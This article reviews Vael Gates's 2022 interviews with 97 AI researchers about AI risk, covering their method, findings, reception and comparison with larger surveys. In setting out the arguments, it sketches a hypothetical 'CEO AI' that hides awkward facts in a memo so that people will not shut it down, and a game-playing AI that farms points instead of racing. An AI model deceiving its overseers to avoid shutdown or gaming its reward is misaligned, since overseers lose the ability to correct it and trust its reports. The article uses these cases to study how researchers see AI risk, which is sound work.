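# Reception and limitations of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers about AI risk

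## What the interviews asked and what they found

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the future of their field. Most of the conversations focused on two arguments that very capable AI systems could be dangerous, and on what the researchers thought of those arguments. Gates and a small team later published most of the transcripts, along with a statistical analysis of all 97 interviews. People who work on AI risk have since used the study in a long-running dispute over whether machine-learning researchers take that risk seriously.

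Gates came to the subject from cognitive science. According to Stanford FSI's profile *Vael Gates*, they earned a doctorate in neuroscience at UC Berkeley in 2021, working on computational models of how people collaborate, and then held a fellowship at Stanford's centers for AI (HAI) and international security (CISAC). Gates later founded Arkose, which FAR.AI's profile *Vael Gates* describes as a nonprofit supporting machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety.

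### Recruitment and format

Gates recruited interviewees by cold email and paid them. The interviews took place on Zoom, lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and were semi-structured, meaning Gates followed a list of questions but could add, drop or reorder them. In a comment headed *Re: "Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers"*, Gates later recalled that the invitation introduced a study of what productive and active AI researchers think about AI and the future of the field. In a seminar talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) explained that the first email left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. Few recipients replied to that email.

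The total of 97 combines two sets of interviews. The larger set came from an academic study, overseen by a university ethics board, of 86 researchers who had papers in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Those interviews ran from 2 February to 4 March 2022. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes the 11 people in the smaller set: six more authors from the same conferences, bringing that group to 92, and five generally more senior researchers whose opinions on safety Gates thought would be particularly useful.

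The 11 interviewees had agreed in advance to the release of anonymized transcripts, but the other 86 had not, and in May 2022 Gates expected their transcripts to stay private. On 29 July Gates asked all 86 for permission. Of the 82 who replied, 72 agreed, which brought the number of public transcripts to 83, including the first 11.

Gates noted that the academic interviews took place just before several new systems came out in April and May 2022, including Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gates also noted that Russia invaded Ukraine partway through the interviews, which several interviewees brought up and which may have affected how dangerous the world in general seemed to them.

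### The questions

Gates usually began with the interviewee's own research, then asked what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Most interviewees had not thought that far ahead.

Gates then gave a short speech about progress in AI, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that could write text, translate and do some coding and arithmetic. Gates suggested that if money, talent, algorithms and hardware kept improving, the result might be very general systems, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", that could replace all current human jobs. Or progress might stall until someone found a new approach. Gates asked whether such systems would ever exist and, if so, when. The study calls them AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and notes that the label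 is loose.

Gates then used the CEO AI to introduce both arguments. Suppose its owner tells it to maximize profit, but also not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Nobody yet knows how to turn wishes like these into a mathematical formula that a machine can optimize, and the difficulty might persist. Gates then asked for the interviewee's opinion of the alignment argument, the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them ..." and that "this is dangerous".

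The second argument Gates asked about was the instrumental incentives argument, the claim that highly intelligent systems "will have an incentive to behave in ways" that keep them from being "shut off or limited in pursuing their goals" and, again, that this is dangerous. In the example, the CEO AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs human approval to go ahead, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out the awkward information. Nobody has given it a survival instinct, but staying in operation is useful for almost any goal it might have.

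Other questions covered policy, colleagues' attitudes, whether interviewees had heard of AI safety or AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), and whether they would work on alignment. Not everyone got every question.

### The answers

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang, with some help from Gates, tagged passages in the interview transcripts with labels such as "valid" or "invalid". Maheen Shermohammed then counted and analyzed the tags. The study's home page, *Interviews*, gives the main results.

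Of the 97 interviewees, 73 (75%) said at some point in the conversation that AGI will happen. Of these, 32% expected it in under 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, while 28% gave a very wide range. The shares add up to more than 100% because several people named more than one period. Another 21 (22% of the total) said only that AGI would never happen, most often because they could not see how current progress would lead to it. Nine people said that it would not happen but also estimated when it might. The team checked four of those transcripts, and in all four the estimate came later in the conversation.

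Some doubters also thought that human biology or creativity was special, that a general intelligence would need a body, or that nobody could build one before understanding the brain. In the anonymous *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist granted that AI capabilities were growing exponentially but said that any curve that eventually flattens out looks exponential at the start. The neuroscientist estimated that AGI was 50 or more years away and declined to be more exact.

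Interviewees split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the instrumental incentives argument called that one valid. But 58 people also called the first argument invalid at some point, and 51 the second, so a fair number must have called the same argument both valid and invalid during one conversation. In the June 2022 talk, before the analysis was finished, Gates had the impression that researchers resisted the second argument more, but the final tallies for the two were nearly the same.

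Interviewees who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect AGI. The reverse relation was weaker, because many who expected AGI still found the arguments unconvincing. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, a companion piece to the analysis, Gates wrote that expecting AGI looks like "approximately a prerequisite" for worrying about AI risk. Gates also found more sympathy for the arguments at higher-ranked universities. Among 67 academics, the rank correlation between a university's ranking (where a lower number is better) and accepting both arguments was −0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Gates did not correct for the many other correlations in the same analysis.

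Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates also asked about working on alignment, though less often when interviewees had rejected the arguments. Of the 55 people who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three more already did such work. Nearly all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive to switch. Those who declined tended to say that the problem was not theirs to solve, that they would need to see examples in current systems, or that they were too far from the forefront of the field to contribute.

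The July email also included two yes-or-no questions for the 86 academic interviewees. Of the 82 who answered, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take new actions in their work. During the interview, those 12 had either said they were not interested in alignment research or given no answer on the point.

### What interviewees objected to

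The most common reply to the alignment argument was that the problem would go away in the normal course of AI development. This category was broad, and Gates admitted in the talk to being somewhat confused about what people meant. Other objections were more specific. Some interviewees said that developers would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them, or that nobody would write an objective function (the mathematical score that a system works to improve) with such dangerous consequences. Others thought alignment did not need to be perfect. Another objection was that humans are misaligned too. People constantly pursue goals that their employers, governments and neighbors do not share, and civilization copes, so a misaligned machine may be no more dangerous than misaligned people.

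Many researchers did accept the alignment argument, partly because they saw the same problem in existing systems. Gates's example in the talk was a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded an AI player for points. The AI found a corner of the course where it could circle indefinitely collecting points instead of racing. The anonymous neuroscientist agreed "completely" with the argument, but for the more political reason that no society or company could ever clearly decide what the objective should be.

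The most common objections to the instrumental incentives argument were that designers would not give an AGI a loss function that produced such incentives, and that human or AI oversight would catch the problem. Some interviewees said that people could always physically stop the machine, or not tell it that it could be shut down. Interviewees also argued that if AGI is several scientific revolutions away, nobody can yet predict how it will fail, and safety work now may be wasted. Gates had some sympathy with this argument, at least for people who expect AGI to take centuries.

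Other interviewees ranked different problems above AI risk rather than rejecting the arguments outright. Seventeen thought people misusing AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale threats. The neuroscientist thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to make society collapse.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto who let Gates publish his transcript under his name, is an unusual case. He had already spent several hundred hours on AI safety research, and the conversation never reached the two scripted arguments. Asked about risks, he named the standard worry about machines that make themselves more powerful, then added, "I'm also just worried about our normal institutions" (Gates 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). He thought governments and social movements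 could run out of control in much the same way, with or without AI, and wondered why people in AI safety did not talk about that more.

### Who the interviewees were

The group was 90% male (87 men, eight women and two others) and young, with an average age of about 31, which the team estimated from graduation dates. PhD students were the largest group, at 38 of the 97, followed by 10 assistant professors and eight postdocs; only three were full professors. Sixty-six worked in academia, 21 in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, though only 27 had taken their first degree there; 11 had taken theirs in China and 11 in India.

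The interviewees' median h-index was 8. A researcher has an h-index of 8 if eight of their papers have at least eight citations each but they don't have nine with at least nine, so a steady record raises it more than a single famous paper does. A few well-established people raised the mean to 14.5. Both figures cover the 86 interviewees with an h-index on record, after the team excluded one value above 200 for someone working mainly outside AI.

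### What Gates and the team published

The results came out piecemeal over nine months.

- 9 May 2022: Gates posted the first 11 transcripts on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.
- 1 June 2022: Gates presented interim results at Stanford in a seminar titled "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", which Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022) advertised as drawing on more than 70 interviews. A recording and text of the talk went up on the EA Forum two weeks later.
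- Early February 2023: Shermohammed's quantitative report appeared, together with a website for technical readers. The launch post, *"AI Risk Discussions" website*, lists the 83 transcripts, the report, reading for researchers and an interactive walkthrough of the arguments by Lukas Trötzmüller.

The walkthrough presents the AGI question and the two arguments in turn. Readers who disagree pick an objection from a list, most of them taken from the interviews, and get a counterargument. In *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller and Gates described it as an attempt to replicate the interview experience, but both doubted that it could replace a real conversation and wondered whether it might make some readers more resistant. After the launch, Gates added transcripts of the interviews with Duvenaud and the computer scientist Michael L. Littman under their real names.

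## How the study has been read and cited

Gates and Shermohammed concluded from the interviews that the arguments for AI risk were new to many researchers, and that a good conversation could change some of their minds. One reader of the first 11 transcripts thought instead that researchers knew the arguments but the AI safety community hadn't listened to what they said. Others have ignored the percentages and used the transcripts as a collection of objections.

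### Researchers who can be persuaded

Gates and Shermohammed addressed their conclusions to field-builders, people who try to bring others into AI safety research. They were optimistic partly because so many interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, though most had never heard of alignment. Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. However, Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

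Much of the advice concerns timelines, because people who expect no AGI rarely worry about it. Gates and Shermohammed told field-builders to be ready to explain why the limits of current systems may not last, and to bring examples, since some interviewees did not know what these systems could do. They thought a fellow AI researcher with a strong technical background might be the best person for this conversation. In their experience, people who had never considered when AGI might arrive were more likely to revise their estimates than those who thought it would never arrive, who often saw the world quite differently.

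They also noticed that many researchers assumed AI companies, governments or society at large were already handling the problem. These researchers might be interested to hear how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the community building AI systems. Field-builders should also explain how the risks of advanced AI differ from misuse by people and from the problems of current systems. They need specific technical problems to offer anyone interested in alignment, ideally ones that suit the person's existing skills. Gates suspected that many interviewees, when asked about working on alignment, thought the question was only whether they were free to take on a related project close to their own research.

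Gates also tried to predict who would be receptive. Sympathy for the arguments was linked to higher-ranked universities, which is good news for field-builders because it suggests that the arguments do not appeal mainly to people at the margins of the field. Interviewees who rejected the arguments also had a lower average h-index. But neither a person's timelines nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would still matter to them months later. The best predictor was whether they said at the time that they had changed their mind (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Gates planned to approach more researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, and fewer in computer vision, but warned that the comparisons between subfields "should not be trusted".

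Unfamiliarity may explain only part of the skepticism. Interviewees who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the arguments, and people who find a worry plausible also tend to read more about it. In notes published with *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates worried that young effective altruists sometimes saw researchers as a crowd of easily influenced recruits. Gates wrote that established researchers have more settled views, and that changing them takes a dialogue fitted to the person. Gates compared this to therapy, where the relationship between the two people affects how openly they can talk.

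Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, had a similar experience. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he described between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other PhD students and some of them very short. Most people were more open than he had expected, and some thought AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars. But even those who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on, so he stopped trying to convince people and only tried to explain why some researchers worry. Hobbhahn was reporting his own conversations, so his account is separate evidence from Gates's interviews.

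Hobbhahn and Gates differ on senior researchers. Postdocs and professors struck Hobbhahn as the most dismissive, whereas Gates found that people who accepted the arguments had a higher average h-index. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, and Gates to only three full professors, so both findings are weak evidence about senior researchers.

### Researchers who know the arguments and disagree

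An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum took the contrary view, under the post that released the first 11 transcripts. The commenter had often asked people in AI safety what AI researchers thought of the arguments, and they usually guessed that researchers hadn't thought much about them. But in the transcripts, many researchers seemed well aware of the arguments and had more nuanced views. The commenter also knew of many who had read at least part of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Many of these researchers had spent their working lives thinking about AGI. The commenter worried that the AI safety community was "insular" and was missing opinions worth hearing.

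Gates replied that most people in the larger set of interviews had not thought much about the distant future or heard of AI alignment. Five of the first 11 interviewees had thought about alignment "uncommonly much", which did not surprise Gates, who had picked those five individually. Gates added that the other researchers' arguments were generally less carefully thought through.

The reply seriously weakens the claim that researchers in general know the arguments, and the final figures on alignment supported it. But someone who has never heard the word "alignment" may still know the problem, and many interviewees recognized it from existing systems. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about insularity, because people in AI safety are out of touch if they can't say what other AI researchers think, whether or not those researchers have read Bostrom.

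Other evidence supports that complaint. Hobbhahn's conversations led him to academic work on robustness and interpretability that he had not known about, and he concluded that people in AI safety sometimes reinvent the wheel. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes their own community had made. All 17 were at least somewhat convinced that AI could be an existential risk. Insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument were among the more common answers. The interviews appeared on the website of FAR.AI, a safety research organization. McLean mentioned Gates's study as a similar project and thanked Gates for comments on a draft, but did not use the study's results.

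People can also know the arguments fairly well and remain unconvinced. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction, or who thought their movement overrated the problem. About 90% had spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 40% had spent at least 100. Many of their objections match those of Gates's interviewees. Some said that current methods lack an essential ingredient of intelligence, that human overseers would catch mistakes, or that people could switch the machine off.

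Trötzmüller recruited these people because they were skeptical, so we can't use them to estimate how common skepticism is among well-informed people. He mentioned Gates's interviews only in a list of resources for outreach and did not draw on their findings.

### A collection of objections

Readers who want to know why researchers disagree have less need for a representative sample, because an objection can be worth answering even if only one interviewee raised it. The anonymous commenter asked for a list of researchers' arguments with counterarguments, and Trötzmüller's walkthrough later provided something close to that.

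Eli Lifland (2022) cited the transcripts in July, before the team had published any percentages. In *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, he sorted his doubts into those that probably should affect his beliefs and those that probably should not. He thought that many smart people's disagreement might be a legitimate reason for doubt, and pointed to Gates's transcripts and Trötzmüller's interviews as recent attempts to learn what such people think. He did not discuss any particular interview, and he still considered AI the biggest known existential risk by a wide margin.

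Severin Field used the interviews more systematically. His *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs. (P(doom) is a nickname for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) To choose which beliefs to ask about, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interviews. He then reworded the top nine objections as statements, some favorable to safety work and some not, which respondents could rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Because Field collected his own ratings, his results do not depend on how many of Gates's interviewees held each belief.

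Field describes the nine statements as the most popular objections in the interviews, which is doubtful. Some clearly match objections raised there, such as the statements that AGI is too far away to worry about and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. But one, that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about, is not an objection to either of Gates's arguments. The list also leaves out the most common reply to the alignment argument, that ordinary progress would solve the problem. Field does not explain how he chose the 42 interviews or ranked the objections. He grouped the statements using a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which may have influenced which ones he chose.

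Field reached a conclusion close to Gates and Shermohammed's. He found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggested that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. However, the short readings he gave respondents had no clear effect on their views.

He also presented his survey as the first systematic study of experts' beliefs about AI safety and their familiarity with it. This overlooks Gates's interviews, which covered both. Field measured familiarity in more detail, though. His respondents rated how well they knew four safety concepts on a five-point scale, while Gates only found out whether people had heard of AI safety and AI alignment.

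### A finding from another study

Field credited Gates's interviews with a finding they did not test. He wrote that machine-learning researchers prefer introductions to AI safety that are written for them by people in their own field, and that are more technical and less philosophical. This finding came from a separate pilot study by Gates and Collin Burns, published in December 2022. Field's wording follows their summary almost exactly, but he cites the *Interviews* page. The confusion is understandable, because the team had used the pilot to choose the recommended reading on the interview website, as they explained in *"AI Risk Discussions" website*. But the citation makes a result from 28 people look as if it came from about 100.

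Gates and Burns had selected authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences and shown them several introductions to AI safety. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best, followed by Gates's own Stanford talk and an article by Sam Bowman. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which were popular among effective altruists, did worst. In their comments, participants objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence.

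Readers on LessWrong doubted that these ratings measured persuasion. One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers could like them without accepting anything controversial. Gates agreed that the readings differed in content as well as presentation, and said the pilot had no data on what researchers believed after reading them. Another reader disliked the idea of choosing arguments by how well they convince people, since that works just as well for false conclusions as for true ones.

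### Beyond the forums

Most of the known discussion of Gates's study took place on the EA Forum and LessWrong, much of it within about a year of the first transcripts. One reader there was preparing projects for AI researchers outside the alignment community and had found the transcripts helpful in deciding what to say to them. Another thought the CEO AI example would make a good introduction to alignment for people who already knew about AI. Later posts that linked to the interview website include a roundup of AI governance research and an article on corporate campaigns, both from the summer of 2023.

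The study seems to have had little influence elsewhere. Stanford FSI directs readers of Gates's biography to the Stanford seminar for the results. Field's 2025 survey appears to be the only research paper that draws on the interviews.

Field later ran his own interview study with Douglas and Krueger, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They spoke to 25 people, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. When they reviewed earlier interviews with researchers, they discussed two small studies, with eight and five participants, but not Gates's. They probably omitted it because both of those studies, like their own, were about automating AI research, a much narrower subject than Gates's.

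## Whether the interviewees represent the field

### Who answered the invitation

Writing from memory in a LessWrong comment, Gates put the response rate for the NeurIPS and ICML sample at "usually <5%". A rate below 5% would mean more than 1,840 invitations for the 92 interviewees from those conferences. Gates thought the sample leaned toward friendly, sociable people who had the time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. Gates paid more for the smaller set of 11 interviews with individually chosen researchers, and doubted that they would have taken part otherwise.

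Friendliness and free time distort the results only if they correlate with particular opinions about AI. A more serious worry is that people who already cared about AI risk were more likely to reply. This would be non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a study differ from those who don't. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which partly addresses this worry. But it did include two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about what attitudes recipients would want their colleagues to have. Researchers with strong opinions about the field, in either direction, had more reason to reply than those who never think about these questions.

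So few researchers replied that, from the interviews alone, almost any share of those invited could have held a given view. Suppose 5% of those invited took part and 75% of the participants said AGI would happen. The share of everyone invited who held that view would be about 4% if all the non-respondents disagreed and about 99% if they all agreed.

Neither extreme is believable, so milder assumptions are more useful. If people who expect AGI were twice as likely to take part as people who don't, the 75% of interviewees who expect it would correspond to 60% of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, it would be 50%. The result for the alignment argument, which 55 of 95 people accepted, is more sensitive to such differences. If people inclined to accept it were only 1.4 times as likely to take part as others, the field would be about evenly split.

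### Chance and small groups

Even a random sample of 97 people would differ somewhat from the whole field by chance. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this error, runs from about 66% to 83% for the share who said AGI would happen (73 of 97) and from 48% to 67% for the share who accepted the alignment argument (55 of 95). The second interval includes values below 50%, so chance alone leaves it open whether most researchers accept the argument. The intervals are calculated as if everyone was equally likely to take part, so they don't account for non-response bias. More interviews would have narrowed them without making the sample less biased.

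The intervals become very wide for single subfields. Of the 17 people in near-term safety and related areas, such as privacy, fairness and interpretability, three (18%) never called the alignment argument valid, with an interval from about 6% to 41%. In natural language processing, seven of 12 people (58%) never did, with an interval from 32% to 81%. The two intervals overlap, even though the second share is about three times the first.

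The team also searched for links between interviewees' characteristics and their answers, but with so many comparisons, some links would be expected to appear by chance. Their first table of demographic correlations compares 12 measures, such as accepting an argument or having heard of AI safety, with 31 characteristics, such as subfield, country and university ranking, which makes 372 pairs, judging by the table's row numbers. Researchers often call a correlation significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if the two things were unrelated. About 19 of 372 unrelated pairs would pass this test by chance, and 17 pairs in the team's table passed it.

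This comparison is rough because the tests are not independent. Five of the 17 correlations involve the same university ranking, and nine concern whether people had heard of AI safety or alignment, which overlap heavily, so one fluke can show up several times. The count gives little reason to trust any particular correlation, though it doesn't prove that all 17 are flukes. The team itself wrote that it would not be fair to call these results significant.

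A strict correction for multiple testing divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.00013. The link between higher-ranked universities and accepting both arguments, which Gates found encouraging, has a p-value of 0.0018 and does not meet that threshold. The results are slightly stronger in the team's second table, which labels the subfields differently. Counted the same way, it covers 360 pairs, of which 26 fall below 0.05, compared with 18 expected by chance. Two of the 26 remain significant after the strict correction, but both reflect a single finding, that people who work on inference were more likely to have heard of AI alignment.

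### What larger surveys found

The best comparison is with the surveys that the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly sent to authors at leading AI conferences. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people chosen at random from those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, the same conferences and year from which Gates had recruited. It received 738 responses (17%) between June and August 2022, a few months after Gates's interviews. At least one person, David Duvenaud, seems to have taken part in both studies, since his name is on AI Impacts' list of participants.

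One question in the AI Impacts survey summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that contains versions of both of Gates's arguments. Of those who answered, 58% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The same share of Gates's interviewees accepted the alignment argument, but the match means little because another 24% of AI Impacts' respondents called the problem moderately important, and counting them would raise the figure to 82%.

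The timelines also look similar when the definitions match. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the combined results of the 2022 survey and a larger one from 2023. In 2022, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2164. Nobody knows why the answers to such similar questions are a century apart. Gates had asked about systems that could replace all current human jobs, which is closer to the second question. The most common estimate in the interviews was 50 to 200 years.

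For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed 20,066 authors from six leading venues and offered them $50 each. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the same as in 2022, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. When asked about Russell's argument, 54% called the problem at least very important.

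A response rate of 15% is better than 5%, but still too low to establish what the invited authors as a whole think. The same worst-case calculation would put the share of them who see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome anywhere from 6% to 91%. AI Impacts' main advantage is that Grace and colleagues investigated who had not replied, using public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations also replied less often. However, most of these characteristics had no clear connection with people's answers about advanced AI. Gates and Shermohammed published no such comparison for the interviews.

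Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has also defended them against the criticism that worried researchers inflate the results. In *FAQ* (2025), she pointed out that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. This is good evidence that a few enthusiasts did not produce the result, but people who find the whole subject silly may still have deleted the email. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part, and two of the 12 who answered wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research.

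Field's 2025 survey is closer to Gates's study in size. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. The sample also included some of his LinkedIn connections and fellows from an AI safety program, and 9% of respondents were safety researchers. Field acknowledged that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. Academics' average agreement with the first statement was about the same as the whole sample's, so the safety researchers do not account for that result. They did lower average agreement with the second, since they clearly disagreed with it while academics leaned slightly toward agreeing.

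| Study | Date | People invited | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews | February–March 2022 | Perhaps 1,840 or more | Usually under 5%, from memory | Is the alignment argument valid? | 58% said yes at some point |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | About 4,271 | 17% | Is Russell's problem important? How likely is an extremely bad outcome? | 58% very important or more; median 5% |
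| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 20,066 | 15% | The same two questions | 54% very important or more; median 5% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 | About 10% | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? Is AGI too far away to worry about? | 77% agreed; 42% agreed |

Two other surveys that Grace and colleagues summarized found somewhat less concern. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, whose median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the target population of 6,323, so this survey has much the same weakness as Gates's interviews. Still, most language researchers were unconvinced in both the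 2022 survey and Gates's interviews, and the survey is much better evidence of this because Gates interviewed only 12 of them.

### Accepting an argument and expecting a catastrophe

None of these surveys asked exactly what Gates did, and the share who called an argument valid is not the same as the share who expect a disaster. Someone can accept the whole alignment argument, including the claim of danger, and still think a catastrophe is unlikely because several other things would have to go wrong first.

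Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the first very capable systems will have seriously flawed goals, a 40% chance that testing and oversight will then fail to catch the problem, and a 25% chance that the resulting damage will be permanent. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. In an interview, this researcher might well call the alignment argument valid. Another researcher might think flawed goals are even more likely but that people will almost always catch them, and arrive at a fraction of 1%.

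Many of Gates's interviewees accepted the arguments but did not want to work on alignment, and AI Impacts' 2022 survey found a similar pattern. Most respondents called Russell's problem at least very important, but the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 5%. A quarter put that chance at 0%, while only 18% dismissed the problem as unreal or unimportant, so presumably some took the problem seriously but saw no chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only 27% thought the problem more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable.

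A researcher could also reject both of Gates's arguments and still give a high probability when AI Impacts asked about extremely bad outcomes, because the question covered any cause, including war and deliberate misuse.

### Career stage, industry and country

Gates compared the interviews with the 2022 AI Impacts data to see which researchers were more worried. The comparison relied on a forum post, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, whose results Gates did not check. The post was not fully independent of Gates, who had commented on it and roughly sorted the survey's respondents into subfields for it.

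According to the post, researchers with five years of experience or less saw greater risk in advanced AI than more senior people did. In the interviews, age made little difference, though those who rejected the arguments were perhaps slightly younger. The 2023 survey's results are closer to those of the interviews, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. They also found no significant link between citations and timelines, whereas Gates had found a weak tendency for interviewees with higher h-indexes to expect AGI sooner.

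The evidence on industry researchers is less clear. In the interviews, academics and people in industry accepted the arguments at similar rates. Gates wrote that in the AI Impacts data, industry researchers were more worried than academics, both about extremely bad outcomes and about losing control of AI. The post also reports that industry researchers were more worried about losing control, but its summary describes academics as significantly *more* concerned about existential risk. The two accounts may refer to different questions, since AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways. Which group is more worried seems to depend on the question, so this evidence gives field-builders little reason to favor either one.

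The interviews and the larger 2023 survey also differ on how researchers in Asia compare with others. Survey respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task about 11 years sooner than other respondents did. In the interviews, people working in Asia were less likely than others to say AGI would happen at all. The comparison is imperfect because the survey result is based on where people studied, not where they worked. Only four of Gates's interviewees worked in China, and the interview result is one of the 17 correlations that could easily be due to chance, so the larger survey deserves much more weight here.

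### Opinion since ChatGPT

Gates finished the academic interviews almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show what researchers think now. Of the two AI Impacts surveys, one came before that release and one after. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The later survey added four venues, but this probably didn't cause the change, because authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as the rest.

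Concern about extinction did not rise with these shorter timelines. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. This is a little surprising, because Gates's interviewees rarely worried about AI risk unless they expected AGI. But AI Impacts had told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, so expecting them sooner did not have to change their answers. Support for giving AI safety research more priority hardly changed, from 68% in 2022 to 70% in 2023.

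More recent evidence is harder to compare. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey in 2025 with about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. According to Grace, only 4% of those invited responded, and the report did not seem to describe any attempt to measure non-response bias. The sample is large enough to make chance error very small, but the survey's response rate was no better than Gates's.

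The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round of a panel that includes AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public. This round repeated a question from the first round, in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions to a panel tracks changes of opinion better than comparing separate samples, but a panel of chosen experts is not a sample of conference authors.

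In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is strong evidence that more than a handful of people inside the companies are concerned about the speed of AI progress. But the signatories were self-selected, and there was no opposing letter for colleagues who disagreed. The letter doesn't show what share of AI company employees are worried, or whether they would accept either of Gates's arguments.

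## How the interviewer, the questions and the coding shaped the answers

### One answer, from question to percentage

In *Interview with cvgig*, Gates first asked what the anonymous neuroscientist worked on, and then what the biggest benefits and risks of AI were. The neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting as the risks. Gates next asked about the world in 50 years or more, and the neuroscientist replied that AI would probably play a smaller role than people think. Neither answer mentioned AI systems with the wrong goals.

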